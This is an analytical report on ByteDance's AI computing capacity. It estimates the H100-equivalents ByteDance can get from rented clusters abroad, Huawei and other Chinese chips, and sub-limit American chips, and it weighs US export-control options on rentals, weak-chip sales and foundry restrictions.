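Researchers often convert AI chips into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, counts one H100 as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is a TPP of 15,832.

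| Source of chips | Assumption | TPP (billions) | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s at 36,000 each | 1.3 | 82,000 | Reported plan, probably part-built |
| Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200s | 0.08 | 5,200 | Loan agreement |
| H200s licensed for China | 10,000 delivered by August | 0.16 | 10,000 | Two anonymous sources |
| Chips below the US limits | One million at just under 1,600 each | 1.6 | 101,000 | Hypothetical |
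| Older American chips in China | A fifth of the country's legal purchases | 1.5 | 92,000 | Assumed share of an estimate |
| Huawei, 2026 | 200,000 to 400,000 chips at half an H100 each | 1.6 to 3.2 | 100,000 to 200,000 | Reported budget, assumed price |
| Iluvatar | 50,000 chips at 0.18 of an H100 each | 0.14 | 9,000 | Reported talks |
| For comparison: OpenAI | All its computing power | 27 | 1.7 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
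| For comparison: Google | All the AI chips it owns | 79 | 5 million | Epoch AI's estimate |

The row for older American chips starts from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count of the country's AI chips by the newsletter ChinaTalk. It estimated that Chinese buyers had legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips with the combined computing power of about 460,000 H100s. The row assumes ByteDance has a fifth of that, which is a guess that matches its estimated share of China's data-centre capacity. It may have more, since it reportedly bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company.

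The table omits what may be ByteDance's largest source. ChinaTalk treats the size of a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor as the biggest variable in its estimate of China's rented capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle, in Southeast Asia, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. At the B200's TPP, that would total 9 billion, about seven times the Aolani plan and more than all the ByteDance rows in the table combined. This was a projection, and Oracle may have installed far fewer chips.

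ChinaTalk estimated China's total supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented chips abroad made up about a million of these, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and reached the same total. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10% instead doubles the total to 5.6 million.

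American companies have far more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, though Google uses them for much more than its own leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, based on the electricity capacity the company disclosed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google's AI lab, DeepMind, at 1 million to 2.5 million.

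The ByteDance rows add up to 400,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, including chips that may never arrive. An Oracle cluster of the projected size would bring the total to about a million. For comparison, Oracle has been building OpenAI a single campus in Abilene, Texas, for more than 300,000 B300-class chips, about eight times as many as Aolani planned for ByteDance.

Money does not explain the gap, since OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026 and ByteDance was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion.

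### Why equal totals are not equally useful

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. A chip also has to hold the model, exchange data with other chips and run the company's software.

**Memory.** The weaker chips could do well on memory bandwidth. The Malaysian cluster's 36,000 B200s can read a combined 288 million gigabytes a second from memory. A million of the weaker chips would match that with only 288 gigabytes a second each, about a fourteenth of the H20's bandwidth. Memory capacity is a bigger problem. One rack of 72 B200s can hold a model with 10 trillion parameters (about 10,000 gigabytes), but holding the same model would take more than 300 of the weaker chips if each had 32 gigabytes.

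Each B200 can exchange about 1,800 gigabytes a second with the others in its rack, while an ordinary data-centre network connection carries perhaps 50. A million small chips linked by ordinary connections could therefore spend much of a training run waiting for one another's results.

The Malaysian cluster needs about 60 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. If a small chip and its memory used 100 watts, a million of them would need 100 megawatts, plus power for the processors and network equipment around them.

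Most AI researchers write code for Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software. Engineers need some months to move a finished model to a new chip, but ByteDance would recover that cost if it then ran the model for billions of requests. An unfamiliar chip would be much more trouble for a research team that changes its models every week.

### ByteDance's Chinese chips

ByteDance bought almost nothing from Huawei in 2025. For 2026 it planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei’s Ascend* (2025). That was nearly half of the 85 billion yuan it then planned to spend on AI processors. The sources attributed the plan to the loss of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and the surge in token use. Feng reported in May that ByteDance was also responding to political risk and to Beijing's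 call to buy Chinese.

The table uses an assumed price of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan per Huawei chip, and the conversion to H100s is also uncertain. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950, which it calls Huawei's most powerful chip, at roughly half an H100. But the older Ascend 910C equals about three quarters of an H100, based on ChinaTalk's figures.

Huawei had struggled to sell large numbers of its 910C chip to private internet companies. Its next chip, the 950PR, did well in customers' tests, and ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order it, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI Chip Earns Credibility with ByteDance, Alibaba Orders* (2026). A month later, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model optimised for Chinese chips, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders. Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026) reported that US export controls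 were already limiting how many chips Huawei could make.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, with high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. It also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

ByteDance has divided its suppliers between training and inference, according to Yicai's *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say*. Iluvatar was offering chips for both.

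The new US restrictions have pushed ByteDance further towards Chinese suppliers. It plans to spend more on its own AI chips in 2027 and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, according to two sources cited in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The sources also said that Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, so ByteDance may have trouble getting the chips it budgets for.

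### What ByteDance has trained abroad

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, in a story carried by The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge told the newspaper that training abroad had increased steadily since the US restricted the H20 in April, according to OODA Loop's article of the same title. A Singapore data-centre operator called the location "an obvious choice" because training a leading model takes the best chips.

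Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad are a more serious obstacle to large-scale training on rented chips abroad than latency, the delay in sending data over a long distance. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can do such training because of latency, but this argument is unconvincing. The chips that have to exchange results constantly are in the same building, and engineers in Beijing can start a training run and check on it with a delay of a fraction of a second.

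ByteDance has said more about training in China. On 3 December Zhu Wenjia, a manager at Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, said that the company had pre-trained Seed-OSS, a model released in 2025, on Chinese chips and planned larger training runs on them, according to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026). Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training. 邓 and 张 summarise Zhu as predicting that Chinese chips will provide crucial support for large-scale training, but according to 东方财富网's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026), Zhu said only that they may.

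Seed-OSS shows that ByteDance can train a useful model with 36 billion parameters on Chinese chips, but not that it can train one with trillions. Zhu also said that ByteDance was still well behind the leading American labs, partly because those labs had more resources.

Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Chinese AI models. These signs may identify the type of chip, but they would not show whether it was rented legally in Malaysia or smuggled into Shanghai.

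Better evidence that rented chips matter comes from what happened when Chinese companies started losing them. In November Reuters reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that its major releases, normally six months apart, could take more than a year each without computing power from abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the new rule, "It sets everyone back in China." These companies would benefit if the rule were relaxed, but Lau was speaking to investors, who would not have welcomed the news. ByteDance may suffer less because it has more money and more suppliers than the start-ups.

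### Control over the chips

Nvidia is the most prominent defender of rentals and says the export rules were designed to allow them. Rentals benefit Washington by keeping the chips outside China, so inspectors can find them and the owner can disconnect a customer. ByteDance also cannot hand them over to the Chinese military or take them apart.

The November rule suggests that Washington can cut off access, but by then Aolani had already been renting H100s to ByteDance for 21 months. ByteDance can still use whatever it trained on them, including in China.

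This is the main objection of critics, including the congressmen Michael Lawler and John Moolenaar. ChinaTalk likewise writes that remote access leaves controls on the best chips "impotent". The objection holds for training but is weaker for inference, because a company that rents chips to answer users' questions loses the service as soon as the owner disconnects it.

By contrast, nobody can take back a chip once ByteDance has bought it from Qualcomm. Washington could stop only future orders, repairs and software updates, so the safeguard for these sales is the chip's low performance.

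### How much weak chips help

Critics of selling chips that fall below the export limits doubt that the chips' lower performance is enough of a safeguard. In July 2025 a group of former officials and security experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the government to block the H20 because it was so good at inference. Their concern about the H20 was reasonable, but whether Qualcomm's chips are as good at inference depends on their unpublished memory specifications.

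Inference chips can also contribute to training. When they take over routine work, ByteDance can use its better chips for something else. They can also produce synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from. Zhu said that 100 trillion tokens of it might take as much computing as generating 1,000 trillion. A chip just under the limit could generate at most about 3,300 tokens a second with a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each one. A million chips would therefore need:

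1,000 trillion ÷ (1 million × 3,300) ≈ 303,000 seconds, or 3.5 days

At a tenth of that speed they would need five weeks, which is still quick. A larger model would generate better text but take proportionally longer. So a ban on strong chips would not stop ByteDance from using weak ones in model development, although it would still need better chips to train on the data.

### Revenue and dependence

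ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the US and China allowed it, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would buy about half a million H200s, at least five times the reported US allowance for the company.

A sale to ByteDance adds to American revenue only if nobody else would have bought the same chips. When Nvidia can sell everything it makes, as it often has, a ban would mostly change who buys the chips. But rental prices in Asia fell after the November rule, which suggests that other customers did not immediately want all the capacity, so at least some of the revenue from ByteDance is probably extra. Nearly all of Qualcomm's revenue from ByteDance would be extra, because Qualcomm has few data-centre customers.

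Supporters of sales also want Chinese companies to stay dependent on American technology. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended renewed H20 sales by saying that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. ByteDance's turn to Huawei after losing access to the H20 partly supports his argument.

But Beijing has been pushing companies toward Chinese chips whatever Washington allows. Bernstein, a research firm, forecast that Huawei would have more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%, according to a column on the Chinese site Huxiu. Chinese regulators had held back Nvidia H200s that the US was willing to license, so looser American rules might not have made much difference. Renting chips abroad may keep Chinese companies more dependent on Nvidia than buying them for use in China would, because Beijing has been less strict about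 renting and ByteDance's researchers keep working with Nvidia's software.

In the short run, refusing to sell to ByteDance does little for Huawei, which already has more demand than it can meet. Over several years, ByteDance's extra orders could pay for new Huawei factories and better software. How much weight to give the short-run and long-run effects depends mainly on when the most important advances in AI are expected. Someone who expects them within two or three years has more reason to restrict chips now, even if that makes Huawei stronger in 2030.

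### ByteDance's own chips

Another objection is that income from AI services running on American chips pays for ByteDance's own chip designs, which could eventually replace the American ones. That income probably makes little difference, because ByteDance made a profit of about $50 billion in 2025 and could afford to design chips even if it rented no B200s.

Qualcomm's expertise and its standing with foundries are harder to replace. Engineers who learn to get one chip into production can use much of that knowledge on the next, so the deal could help ByteDance even if the first chip were slow.

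The foundry rule limits this more than a ban on weak chips would. After the November changes, TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and generally steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, according to AsiaOne. Those processes are more than a decade old. Even if ByteDance learned a lot from Qualcomm, it might have nowhere to make a competitive chip of its own except Chinese foundries, which are already short of capacity.

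### Watching instead of banning

The US could also allow more rentals and require operators to report who their customers are. ChinaTalk recommends such reporting even if Washington does not intend to stop the rentals, because officials cannot otherwise know how much computing power Chinese companies have. The Biden administration proposed a version of this reporting requirement in January 2024.

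BIS was gathering some of this information by August 2026. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, BIS began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reporting would help the government set a sensible threshold and notice a very large cluster early, but it would not reveal what a customer was training.
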